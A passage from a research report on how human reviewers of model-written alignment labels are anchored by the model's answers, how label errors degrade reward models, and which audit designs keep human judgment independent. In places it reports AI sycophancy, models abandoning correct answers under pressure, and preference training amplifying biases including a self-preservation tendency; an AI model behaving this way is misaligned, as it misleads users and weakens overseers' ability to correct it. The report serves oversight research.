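If a model is more accurate than the person checking it, following the model will usually improve the labels, even though the anchored reviewers discussed so far have looked worse in every respect. The strongest evidence for this comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

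The researchers compared the results with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When the AI was stronger, the combination did considerably worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When the person was stronger, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46).

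Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. They gained 14 percentage points by using the AI's advice and would have gained another 4 by always following it. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

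Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built an automated version of the review that covers only generative AI and uses almost entirely different studies. Its October 2026 run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Results varied widely in both reviews, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. AI agents extracted the data for the newer review. The researchers checked small samples themselves and had a model from another family check more, but they warn that agreement between the two models doesn't establish accuracy.

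The defence applies to alignment labels whenever reviewers spoil more correct labels than they fix wrong ones. The blind reviewers in the invented audit catch 75 per cent of errors and contradict 5 per cent of correct labels. If a better model gets only 100 of 2,000 labels wrong, they will correct 75 errors but replace 95 correct labels with wrong ones. If the developer adopts all their changes, the dataset will have 120 errors instead of 100. The anchored reviewers would leave 112, and reviewers who copied the model would leave 100. At the blind reviewers' rates, adopting their changes makes the data worse whenever the model's error rate is below 6.25 per cent.

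Yet the blind reviewers remain the most useful auditors. They disagree with the model on 170 of the 2,000 labels, or 8.5 per cent, and the correction formula converts this to the true error rate of 5 per cent. The copiers produce the best labels but find no errors. A developer can get both benefits by using the blind verdicts to measure the model's errors and keeping those verdicts out of the training data.

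The arrangement that gives the highest accuracy can still leave most of a model's mistakes unexamined. When Jain and colleagues had people rate only the 280 low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when the people also saw search results and quoted evidence. But the published figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that nobody checked and 111 of the 280 that people did. An auditor who looked only at the human ratings would have missed more than half of the assistant's errors.

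### When human judgment is the standard

The argument for deferring to the model depends on knowing that the model is more accurate than the reviewer. That was possible in the experiments because the participants' opinions didn't affect whether a hotel review was fake or which species a bird belonged to. Condorcet's theorem and its successors also require a standard of correctness that is independent of the vote.

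No such outside fact settles whether the flatmate message is "harmful". For subjective labels, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one a chosen procedure would produce, such as a decision by a panel of experts. For alignment data, the natural choice is the judgment of the people who wrote the guideline. A model could still apply their guideline better than an ordinary reviewer, especially if it had learned from many of their decisions. But the developer can show this only by comparing the model's and the reviewer's labels with judgments the writers made without seeing the model's label.

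If the developer uses labels from anchored reviewers instead, the model can outscore a reviewer who is more accurate. For example, if one anchored reviewer's answers to the 1,000 messages serve as the answer key, the model scores 89 per cent and a blind reviewer 83 per cent, even though the blind reviewer is right 91 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent. The developer would conclude that reviewers should defer to the model more. Crowdworkers' labels inflated GPT-4's F1 score on the New York quotes in much the same way.

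The defence still works for slips. If a model is better than people at noticing whether a message mentions an employer, a reviewer who follows it will make fewer mistakes, and anyone can confirm this by checking the message. The defence is weakest for data meant to record people's own preferences. If a developer asks a reviewer which of two answers they like better, a model can predict the choice, but it can't be more accurate about it than the reviewer. If the reviewer changes their answer after seeing the prediction, the developer no longer knows what they would have chosen without it.

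## Do approved datasets carry the model's reading into the next model?

Suppose a model counts embarrassment as harm, reviewers approve its labels, and developers train a new model on them. The new model might also treat embarrassment as harm, and the developers could point to human approval of the data. This can happen only if reviewers see the model's answers and approve some of its errors, and the new model learns those errors in training. The experiments on labels, rationales and critiques show that people who see an answer often miss its mistakes. They don't show how often real projects give reviewers the model's answer, or how the remaining mistakes affect the new model.

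### What reviewers see in practice

Researchers have used model-written alignment material for several years. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) recounts how Perez and colleagues (2022) used evaluations written by a language model to document sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that affirm a user's beliefs.

The human role has varied widely between developers' projects. In the Constitutional AI pipeline, people supplied no harmlessness comparisons, so there was no human verdict for the model to influence. OpenAI's contractors edited critiques that CriticGPT had written, so they saw the model's judgment from the start. Both projects are at least two years old, and neither shows how these companies audit their data now. Most newer examples come from research groups, and many concern tests of models rather than training data.

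*PrivacyAlign* (2026) is one of the studies closest to an alignment audit. Its annotators compared two actions that an AI agent might take with someone's private information. They marked whether each action leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, said which they preferred, and explained why. After answering, they saw an analysis of the item and could revise their answers. The analysis may have influenced the revisions, so it matters whether developers train on the first answers or the revised ones. A language model also scored the annotators' explanations. The researchers reviewed anyone whose explanations it often flagged, and removed all the work of those they confirmed as poor annotators. The model could therefore affect the dataset by influencing which annotators were reviewed, even though it hadn't influenced their first answers.

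*MR-Align* (2025) trains models to reason more factually, and its automated pipeline labels each step of a model's reasoning with one of 15 strategies. Two doctoral students labelled steps "independently" and chose exactly the same labels 51 per cent of the time. They agreed with the pipeline about as often, and the researchers judged its labels reliable enough for training. "Independently" means that the students worked apart from each other, but they may still have seen the pipeline's labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, is clearer about this. A second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the labels of either the first expert or the model judge.

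Several recent safety evaluations also kept the model's labels hidden. The six annotators for *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise risks, never saw the model judge's verdicts. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator labelled 150 responses without seeing the automated judge's labels. The annotator agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 responses drawn at random, including all 14 that the judge had marked as harmful. But on 25 responses chosen because the judge had called them either safe or a failure to understand the request, they agreed on only 15. The 93 per cent figure is a fair estimate for the dataset as a whole, but the judge was much less reliable at distinguishing safe responses from misunderstandings.

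*Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether chatbots notice time-sensitive dangers. Its annotator had to choose a final label for each item before seeing the recorded one, and the two labels matched on about 85 per cent of 144 items. Agreement was lowest on control conversations, from which the researchers had removed the safety problem. The annotator thought 11 of the chatbots' replies still claimed the problem was there, but those replies had been recorded as not claiming it.

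*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing facts about speakers from their words, revealed the model's answers only after annotators had given their own, and cites anchoring experiments by Schroeder and by Choi as the reason. Comparing the two sets of answers showed that, on a set of disputed items, most of the labels the annotators had applied were right, but they had often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged. For instance, the model caught an Italian remark that some food didn't look vegetarian, which the annotators had overlooked.

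#### Approving and correcting the model's answer

Other projects have people edit the model's work, usually because it is cheaper. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the structure of models' reasoning, one person corrected a model's annotations of 30 pieces of reasoning. The researchers say they lacked the resources to annotate from scratch, and warn that annotating from scratch would probably have lowered the agreement. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset for self-driving cars, experts also corrected labels that a model had proposed, and a second expert audited the corrected version. The researchers say this reduces the model's systematic biases but cannot eliminate them.

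Seeing a label in advance may do little damage when the label is easy to check. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that grade models' answers, told annotators in its instructions that the answer type shown was "pre-annotated" and that they should correct it if it was wrong. Identifying a question's answer type probably takes much less interpretation than deciding what counts as harm.

The procedure in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) gave the model's rationale much more influence. Two annotators read a document, a statement about it and the rationale, then judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether any of it was debatable. If both found it correct and beyond debate, the researchers concluded that the original label was wrong. Many of the original labels may well have been wrong, and the researchers rechecked the annotators' work, revising 65 annotations in 106 cases.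 But because both annotators had read the same rationale, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged the statement without it.

*AlphaDiana* (2026), which measures how AI agents solve reasoning problems, used both arrangements. Three annotators sorted 120 steps of the agents' work into six categories. They categorised 60 steps without seeing the model's labels. For the other 60, they saw the model's suggestion and could accept it or choose another category. When the labels were hidden, they agreed with the model 76 per cent of the time, so people can agree with a model fairly often without seeing its answer. The two sets contained different steps, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of seeing a suggestion.

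These examples show that blind review is practical and that some teams already use it. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show what share of alignment data is reviewed this way.

### A blind trial that the researchers abandoned

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* tried both kinds of review and explains the choice to show the labels. The paper used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to label 10,000 Polish texts for 24 properties, such as whether a text was ironic, offensive or trustworthy, and then trained four smaller models on those labels. Two people checked a small sample.

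When the researchers hid DeepSeek's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 per cent longer, so they showed the labels again for the remaining 160 texts. In the same time, the annotators could have labelled only about 107 texts without seeing DeepSeek's labels.

That choice makes sense for a team that wants to correct as many labels as possible, but it is harder to defend if the team wants to estimate how often the model is wrong, because a small fall in agreement can be a large proportional rise in apparent errors. If agreement drops from 80 to 76 per cent when the labels are hidden, disagreement rises from 20 to 24 per cent, so the unblinded check would have missed a sixth of the disagreements. A sample of 107 independent labels gives a less precise estimate than a sample of 160, but the larger sample doesn't remove an error that affects every label in the same direction.

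The researchers measured agreement with *positive specific agreement*, which is equivalent to an F1 score and ignores the many cases where neither side applied the label. Agreement was .82 between the model and one annotator, .80 between the model and the other, and .79 between the two annotators. Anchoring could produce this pattern, since both annotators were responding to the same labels, but so could a model that is more consistent than people. The annotators in *AlphaDiana* also agreed with the model more than with one another when its labels were hidden.

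People checked 200 texts, or 2 per cent of the dataset. Their approval mattered mainly because it gave the researchers a reason to trust the other 98 per cent. Most audits of alignment data probably affect training in the same way. Reviewers correct a few labels, but their agreement rate helps developers decide whether to use the rest.

The smaller models were tested on labels that also came from DeepSeek's annotations, so their scores would not have revealed a misreading by DeepSeek. One model scored .97 for "trustworthy" and .81 for "ironic", which shows that it had learned how DeepSeek used those words. Polish readers may use them differently.

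### What hidden errors do to a reward model

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) traces mistaken preferences from the annotator to the reward model (also called the preference model), which scores answers during training. The first experiment adapts a psychological test of *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, without telling them. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four.

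One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Forty per cent of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. About a third of the explanations matched the worker's original answer, which suggests that some people remembered their reasons and either didn't notice the swap or didn't mention it. The page displayed only one answer, whereas professional annotation tools often display both. A system that stores only the final label would have recorded no objection in any of these cases.

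Wu made these swaps deliberately, and no model had suggested the answers, so the 91 per cent figure does not estimate how often reviewers accept a model's wrong label. It does suggest that asking people to confirm their earlier judgments is a weak way to detect problems with them.

#### Swapping labels before training

Wu's next experiment tested what such errors do if they get into training data. The same Anthropic dataset contains 160,800 training pairs, each with one answer marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". Wu swapped the marks on a random share of the pairs and trained reward models on the result. A reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training reduces the quantity

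−log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is the *margin*, and a larger margin means that the model favours the chosen answer more strongly.

For DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, the average margin on unaltered test pairs fell by half when about 16 per cent of the training labels were wrong. For Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, the same drop took about 33 per cent. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, changed much less. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

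| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Swapping 10 per cent of the labels changed the model's preference on one test pair in nine, but many of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

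A short calculation shows why the margin can shrink so much while accuracy holds up. Suppose people prefer one answer to another with probability *p*, and a share *s* of the labels are swapped at random. The training data will then favour that answer with probability

*q* = (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is .90 and *s* is .16, *q* is about .77. The corresponding margin, the log-odds, falls from 2.2 to 1.2, which is a little over half its original size. Because *q* is above .50, the reward model should still score the same answer higher. Random swaps weaken a preference but don't reverse it as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

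#### Errors on close calls

The damage was much greater when Wu concentrated the swaps on close calls. Wu swapped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins in one version, and on the 30 per cent with the largest in another. Swapping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's preference on 40 per cent of test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of the labels at random. Swapping the clear cases left the signal largely intact and changed DeBERTa's preference on 23 per cent. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close calls.

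This result is discouraging for audits, because labels that depend on how someone reads a guideline are often close calls, and reviewers find errors in close calls the hardest to catch. However, the experiment is more extreme than an audit would be, since Wu reversed every close call and real reviewers would correct at least some of the wrong labels.

Wu also tested whether weaker reward models choose worse answers. For each of 200 requests, a language model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on unaltered labels then judged the choice. Picking the highest-scoring answer gave a clear improvement when the reward model had been trained on clean labels, but it was no better than picking at random when half of the labels had been swapped. Even so, the damaged reward model's top scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

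These reward models are small by current standards, and larger ones may tolerate more errors. The original labels also contain mistakes. Wu puts the existing noise at 10 to 15 per cent, and the workers in the first experiment agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 per cent of the time. The judge model was also trained on those labels.

Replacing people with language models would not necessarily help. When Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected, nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when told that the other answer was much better and asked to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91 per cent of the time.

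### When the errors point the same way

Most of Wu's tests used random errors, but a model that misreads a guideline makes the same mistake repeatedly. Beck and colleagues also note that errors are more systematic when people correct a machine's labels than when they label alone. For such errors, the calculation about random swaps is too optimistic.

Suppose 5 per cent of the pairs in a dataset compare a blunt but acceptable message, like the one to the flatmate, with a vaguer one that spares the recipient embarrassment. The model always labels the vaguer message as better, though the people who wrote the guideline would always choose the blunt one. Reviewers check every pair and catch wrong labels at the same rates as in the invented audit of 1,000 labels, which were 75 per cent for blind reviewers and 45 per cent for anchored reviewers. Blind reviewers would leave 25 per cent of these pairs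 wrong, and a reward model should still learn to favour blunt messages, though less strongly than it would from correct labels. Anchored reviewers would leave 55 per cent wrong, and the reward model should learn to favour the vaguer messages.

The preference reverses even though the remaining errors make up less than 3 per cent of the dataset. A reward model that got every such pair wrong would lose at most five percentage points of accuracy, and it would lose less if the test labels came from the same anchored reviewers. The calculation assumes that the reward model can recognise these pairs as a group and doesn't learn the opposite from the rest of the data. If reviewers checked only a sample, blind review would correct few labels. It would help mainly by revealing a higher error rate, and only if the developers acted on it.

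Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if sustained stress shifts annotators' preferences in a consistent direction, averaging over many annotators won't remove the shift, even if each of them works independently, and the reward model will learn it. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on how large the effect of stress might be. The same reasoning should apply to a shift caused by proposed labels.

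Choosing a more accurate model to propose the labels might not solve the problem either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared several models' labels for online comments with human labels. On the harder comments, the models agreed with one another more than with the people, which suggests a shared systematic bias. In a later analysis, labels from the models with the best F1 scores also produced results that differed more from those from human labels. A second model may miss the same errors as the first, and a developer who selects a model by its F1 score could end up with a larger bias.

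#### How preference training can amplify a bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that preference training can also make an unwanted habit much more common. They first trained a model to give two kinds of answer to requests containing "can you". About half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", whether or not this was relevant, while the rest were worse and didn't mention it.

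GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79 per cent of the time. But the answers that mentioned "AI" were usually better, so it tended to rank them higher overall. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1 per cent only the rejected one did. When people did the ranking in a separate survey, the figures were 36 and 1 per cent.

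The researchers trained the model on these preferences, and the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The quality of its answers also improved, so a developer who measured only quality would have judged the training a success. In similar experiments, using a reward model to pick the best of several answers amplified at least eight other kinds of bias, including sexism, advertising for Tesla and a tendency towards self-preservation.

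Two further tests help show whether a habit can pass from one model to the next. Hahm and colleagues used the biased preferences to train two models that had never had the habit. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. These increases were far smaller than the original model's. The researchers also mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up 5 per cent of the mixture, a reward model trained on it favoured the habit about as strongly as one trained on the original biased dataset.

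The mechanism differs from anchoring because the people in the survey never saw a proposed label. Their preferences were reasonable, since the answers they chose were better, but a label records which answer won without recording why. Blind review would not prevent this, because it hides the model's verdict from reviewers but still has them read answers the model wrote, and those answers can be biased too.

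When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the habit did not spread, but even a slight advantage in quality for answers with the keyword amplified it. Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model had considerably reduced the bias by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the keyword to quality, and say it is still unknown whether a link strong enough to cause trouble arises in normal training.

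### The missing experiment

Some evidence therefore supports each part of the chain, but no published experiment seems to have tested the whole chain. Such an experiment would train one model on labels that people had reviewed blind and another on the same labels after unblinded review, then compare how the two models interpret the guideline. Two studies come fairly close.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports an experiment in which the same annotators labelled three sets of preference pairs with different amounts of help. The researchers used each set to improve a reward model that started with an average score of 71.0 on several benchmarks.

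| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the pair, with a suggested guideline for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance, but the last is too large to be. Help from models seems to have made the data better, though some of the benefit probably came from search engines and running code, which supply evidence instead of a verdict. The benchmarks also measure how well a reward model picks good answers in general, and weren't designed to test whether it had adopted the helper model's interpretation of a disputed word.

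If a reviewer on the project had approved a misreading, it could have influenced labels that no person ever saw. When the researchers had language models label further pairs, they gave the models, as examples, similar pairs that people had already verified. They also trained a separate reward model on all the verified pairs, then used it to help decide which of many millions of other pairs to keep.

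In the other study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, students labelled tweets about pandemic measures, some with a model's suggestions and some without. The researchers had trained that model on 200 tweets labelled by experts. They then trained a new model on each group's labels and tested these new models on the experts' tweets. The models trained on labels from students with suggestions did better than the one trained on labels from students without them.

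The researchers conclude that the suggestions passed the experts' knowledge on to the students. The new models then learned it from the students' labels. This is the best available evidence that an interpretation can pass from one model to another through people's approval. Here the interpretation came from experts, so passing it on was an improvement, but a misreading might spread in the same way. The study had only seven students in each group, and the model that made the suggestions had been trained on the test tweets, so the students might have learned how these experts labelled these tweets as well as how to judge tweets in general.

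A direct test would need one model to propose labels for items that include known differences of interpretation, such as messages that embarrass someone without harming them. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to blind or unblinded review of the same items. Because blind review takes longer, they would have to compare the two methods once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal reviewer time. They would also have to train several copies of each model, since two training runs on the same data can give different results.

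In this experiment, the people who wrote the guideline would have to label the test items without seeing any model's answer. If unblinded reviewers labeled them instead, the model trained on unblinded labels could appear better because it had learned the same misreading. Berzak and colleagues found that a grammar program looks more accurate when its test answers come from people who corrected its output. Many language datasets made this way are used for both training and testing.

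Average accuracy would not be enough, for the reasons Wu's results show. The researchers would have to look separately at the disputed items. Suppose the new model calls 80 of 100 embarrassing but harmless messages "harmful" when it learns from the original labels without any review, and 20 of them after blind review. If it calls 50 of them harmful after unblinded review, then

(50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = .5,

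so half of the misreading that blind review would have removed has survived. The researchers would also need to check how the new model behaves when a user asks for such a message, since a small shift in a reward model could grow or fade during later training. If the new model then labelled data for its own successor, a second round of the experiment could measure whether the misreading became stronger.

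## Which review designs keep the human judgment separate?

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to choose a review design mostly on evidence from other fields. The designs differ in what reviewers see, when they see it and which items they check. Most protect only part of the human judgment from the model's influence, so an audit will usually need more than one design.

### Blind review of a random sample

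The most direct way to get an independent judgment is to have people label a random sample of items without seeing the model's labels or reasoning. Because every item is equally likely to be chosen, the rate at which people disagree with the model in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate across the whole dataset.

Breast cancer screening offers a precedent. In Europe, two readers usually examine each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms whose two readers worked without seeing each other's conclusions. The first readers called back 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers called back another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. This raised the number of cancers found by 13 per cent and added 530 false alarms.

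Every reading in that study was blind, so the study shows what a separate second opinion adds but not how much of the benefit comes from blinding. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, blinded readers call back more women and find more cancers than unblinded ones. Even so, the profession hasn't settled whether to blind the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that few researchers have studied the question, and that the latest European guidance dropped an earlier recommendation for blinding, except in research.

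A more direct comparison comes from firearms examiners, who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases and then have a colleague review their conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study, found that the odds of the two disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high under blind review, where the reviewer doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion. If unblinded reviewers disagreed in 5 per cent of cases, for example, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21 per cent. The study doesn't show who was right, but it suggests that unblinded review conceals many differences of opinion.

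Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which examiners focused on the few markings that matched and overlooked clear signs that two cartridge cases came from different guns. Unblinded verification by other examiners made the problem worse.

Blinding also works only as well as the software enforces it. UK screening systems let second readers unblind themselves. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes an older Dutch arrangement in which second readers tried not to look at the first reader's opinion before deciding. The Dutch programme planned to replace this with blinded reading and automatic storage of both readers' scores. An alignment audit could enforce blinding by hiding the model's label until the reviewer has submitted an answer.

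The main drawback is the time required. Hiding the labels made the work about 50 per cent slower in the project on Polish texts. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiments, who often had to search the web, averaged between 13 and 25 ratings per paid hour, depending on the experiment. At those speeds, 1,000 items would take between 40 and 77 hours.

A random sample is also an inefficient way to find errors to fix. If 2 per cent of labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 items will contain only about 20 mistakes. When the reviewer and the model disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong, so someone who knows what the guideline means has to decide, ideally without knowing which answer came from the model.

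### Judging first, then seeing the model's analysis

Forensic scientists have a procedure called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner analyses crime-scene evidence and records the findings before seeing the suspect's sample or other information that might influence the reading. The examiner then receives that material in stages and documents any change of mind.

The annotators for *PrivacyAlign*, the dataset about AI agents and private information, worked in a similar way. They had to commit to their judgments of two messages and write an explanation of at least 12 words before they saw a model's analysis. The analysis listed the information in each message, including anything that appeared in only one of them. The researchers had told the model not to judge what was private or relevant. After seeing the analysis, annotators could change any of their answers.

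The finished dataset contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people. The researchers say the analysis can correct oversights without anchoring the first judgment. But the revised answers are not protected from anchoring, and the paper does not report how often people changed their answers or in which direction. Even a list without a verdict can direct attention. In one published example, about an email to a school, the analysis mentions that one version copies in the school nurse and that both reveal a family's money troubles.

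Even the first answers were slightly exposed to the model's influence. Each annotator judged six items and saw the analysis after each one, so they had read five model analyses of such messages before judging the sixth. The researchers limited this exposure by allowing each person only one batch, but a reviewer who works for months could gradually learn to interpret the guideline as the model does.

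Sudheendra and Srivastava kept the human judgment separate by having annotators label all 500 remarks before they saw any of the model's reasoning. They also didn't tell annotators that a second round was coming, in case people put off hard decisions until then. The surprise would work only once with the same reviewers, but any audit can hold back the model's analysis until reviewers finish a whole batch.

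#### How much does deciding first help?

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it misidentified the ingredient to replace.

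Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs. They either chose first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows the results when the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

| Help | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
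|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people using them still did much worse than people who never saw the AI's suggestion. These figures combine all three designs, whose results did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

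An audit should treat the first answer as the independent judgment and the revised answer as a possible correction. Revised answers can still produce better data. Across all the meals, people with either kind of help identified the right ingredient 56 or 57 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent without help. If the software stores both answers, the developer can use the first to measure the model's errors and the second to look for the reviewer's slips.

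People rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that let reviewers choose their favourite tool might therefore end up with one that makes them miss more errors.

### Evidence without a verdict

Reviewers can also get help that doesn't include an answer. In fact-checking, quoted sources improved accuracy without measurably increasing over-reliance, although the benefit disappeared as workers gained practice. For the flatmate message, reviewers might see the guideline's definition of harm and a few messages that the guideline's writers had already judged.

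This version is untested, and its weak point is how the developer selects the evidence. A model that counts embarrassment as harm might retrieve earlier cases about embarrassment and leave out cases about debt. The developer could give every reviewer the whole guideline and choose past cases by a fixed rule, including some decided each way. The few people qualified to decide those cases would still have to do it without a model's help, which is slow.

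Too little evidence can also keep annotators from noticing omissions. The *PrivacyAlign* annotators saw the two messages but not the emails, calendars and other records the agent had searched, so they judged whether one message left something out largely by comparing it with the other. They would have had little chance of noticing an important fact that both messages omitted.

### Choosing from the full list of labels

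Clicking "approve" is usually easier than correcting a label. A review design can remove that difference by making reviewers choose a label themselves, whether or not they agree with the model.

In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) built a system for evaluating AI applications at GovTech, a Singapore government agency. Reviewers see a model's suggested label and the passages it highlighted, but must select their own answer from all the options in the scoring guide. This requirement is meant to reduce automation bias.

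Tan and colleagues did not measure whether the system keeps the human judgment separate from the model's. Eight people from four teams tried it for three weeks and reviewed about 40 outputs. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said it made evaluation more efficient. The pilot had no comparison group, and the researchers state that it did not test whether the evaluations were correct.

Other experiments give reasons for doubt. Most of the New York crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions also had to select labels themselves, and their answers still moved a long way towards GPT-4's. Berzak and colleagues made their reviewers approve or correct every word's annotation, and the parser's answer still influenced them. Making agreement and disagreement equally easy may stop reviewers from approving labels to save a click, but the suggestion can still influence their judgment.

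The weakness matters more in *KALEIDOSCOPE* because the system uses the reviewers' labels to decide which model judges can score outputs automatically. A judge passes only if its F1 score against those labels is above .5. If reviewers have shifted towards the suggested labels, a judge that makes similar suggestions is more likely to pass. Hiding the suggestions on the items used for this test would remove the problem and add little work, since people review only a fifth of the outputs by default.

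### Planted errors

An auditor can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by taking items whose correct labels are known, giving them wrong labels, and mixing them into the ordinary work. The share that reviewers flag estimates their detection rate, which the auditor can use to adjust the measured error rate for the whole dataset.

*A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes 21 cartridge comparisons that the Dutch police invented and submitted to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real cases in 2015 and 2016. The University of Twente supervised the tests, which produced 53 conclusions that the researchers could compare with the truth. The program shows that a laboratory can test its examiners during ordinary work, though realistic tests are evidently slow to produce.

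In alignment data, it is easier to test reviewers with planted slips than with planted differences of interpretation. A developer can change "small claims court" to "employer" in a rationale in seconds. To plant a misreading of "harm", the developer needs items that the guideline's writers have already decided, and a rationale that makes the misreading as convincing as the model's real mistakes. A test that plants only slips would overstate the reviewers' detection rate.

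Planting errors also changes the work being measured. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the auditor adds 50 deliberately wrong ones, the share of wrong labels rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Reviewers who meet more errors have more reason to check, so their measured detection rate may be higher than their usual one. A developer could use this effect to keep reviewers alert by planting errors in every batch. In either case, the developer has to remove the planted labels before training.

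### Sending people the doubtful items

Many projects save time by asking people to check only the model's low-confidence labels. Jain and colleagues made their fact-checks more accurate this way.

The design has a serious gap as an audit, because more than half of the assistant's mistakes were among the 1,638 sentences that nobody would have reviewed. The error rate there was about 7.6 per cent, which may seem safe, but a random sample of 200 of those sentences would have contained about 15 errors.

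The gap could be worse for alignment labels, because confidence in that experiment measured only how consistently the assistant repeated its verdict over 50 runs. A model that misreads a word in the guideline may give the same wrong verdict every time. If it called the flatmate message "harmful" in all 50 runs, the system would accept that label with full confidence. Low confidence identifies items on which the model's verdict varies between runs, so it is better at finding borderline cases than at finding consistent misreadings.

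Confident labels can also be wrong, so each one needs some chance of review. A developer can still send reviewers most of the doubtful items, as long as the error estimate accounts for the uneven sampling. Disagreement with a second model can also reveal some confident mistakes, but not mistakes that both models make.

### Warnings, bonuses and the EU AI Act

Some measures try to make people more careful while leaving the model's answer in view. Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results, and did not remove over-reliance in the fact-checking experiments. Warnings did not remove it either, since fact-checkers who saw several of them and read the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still missed more of its mistakes than people working alone. The warnings may have helped a little, but every assisted group received them, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Training was also not enough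 for the doctors in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of it on language models and still made more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

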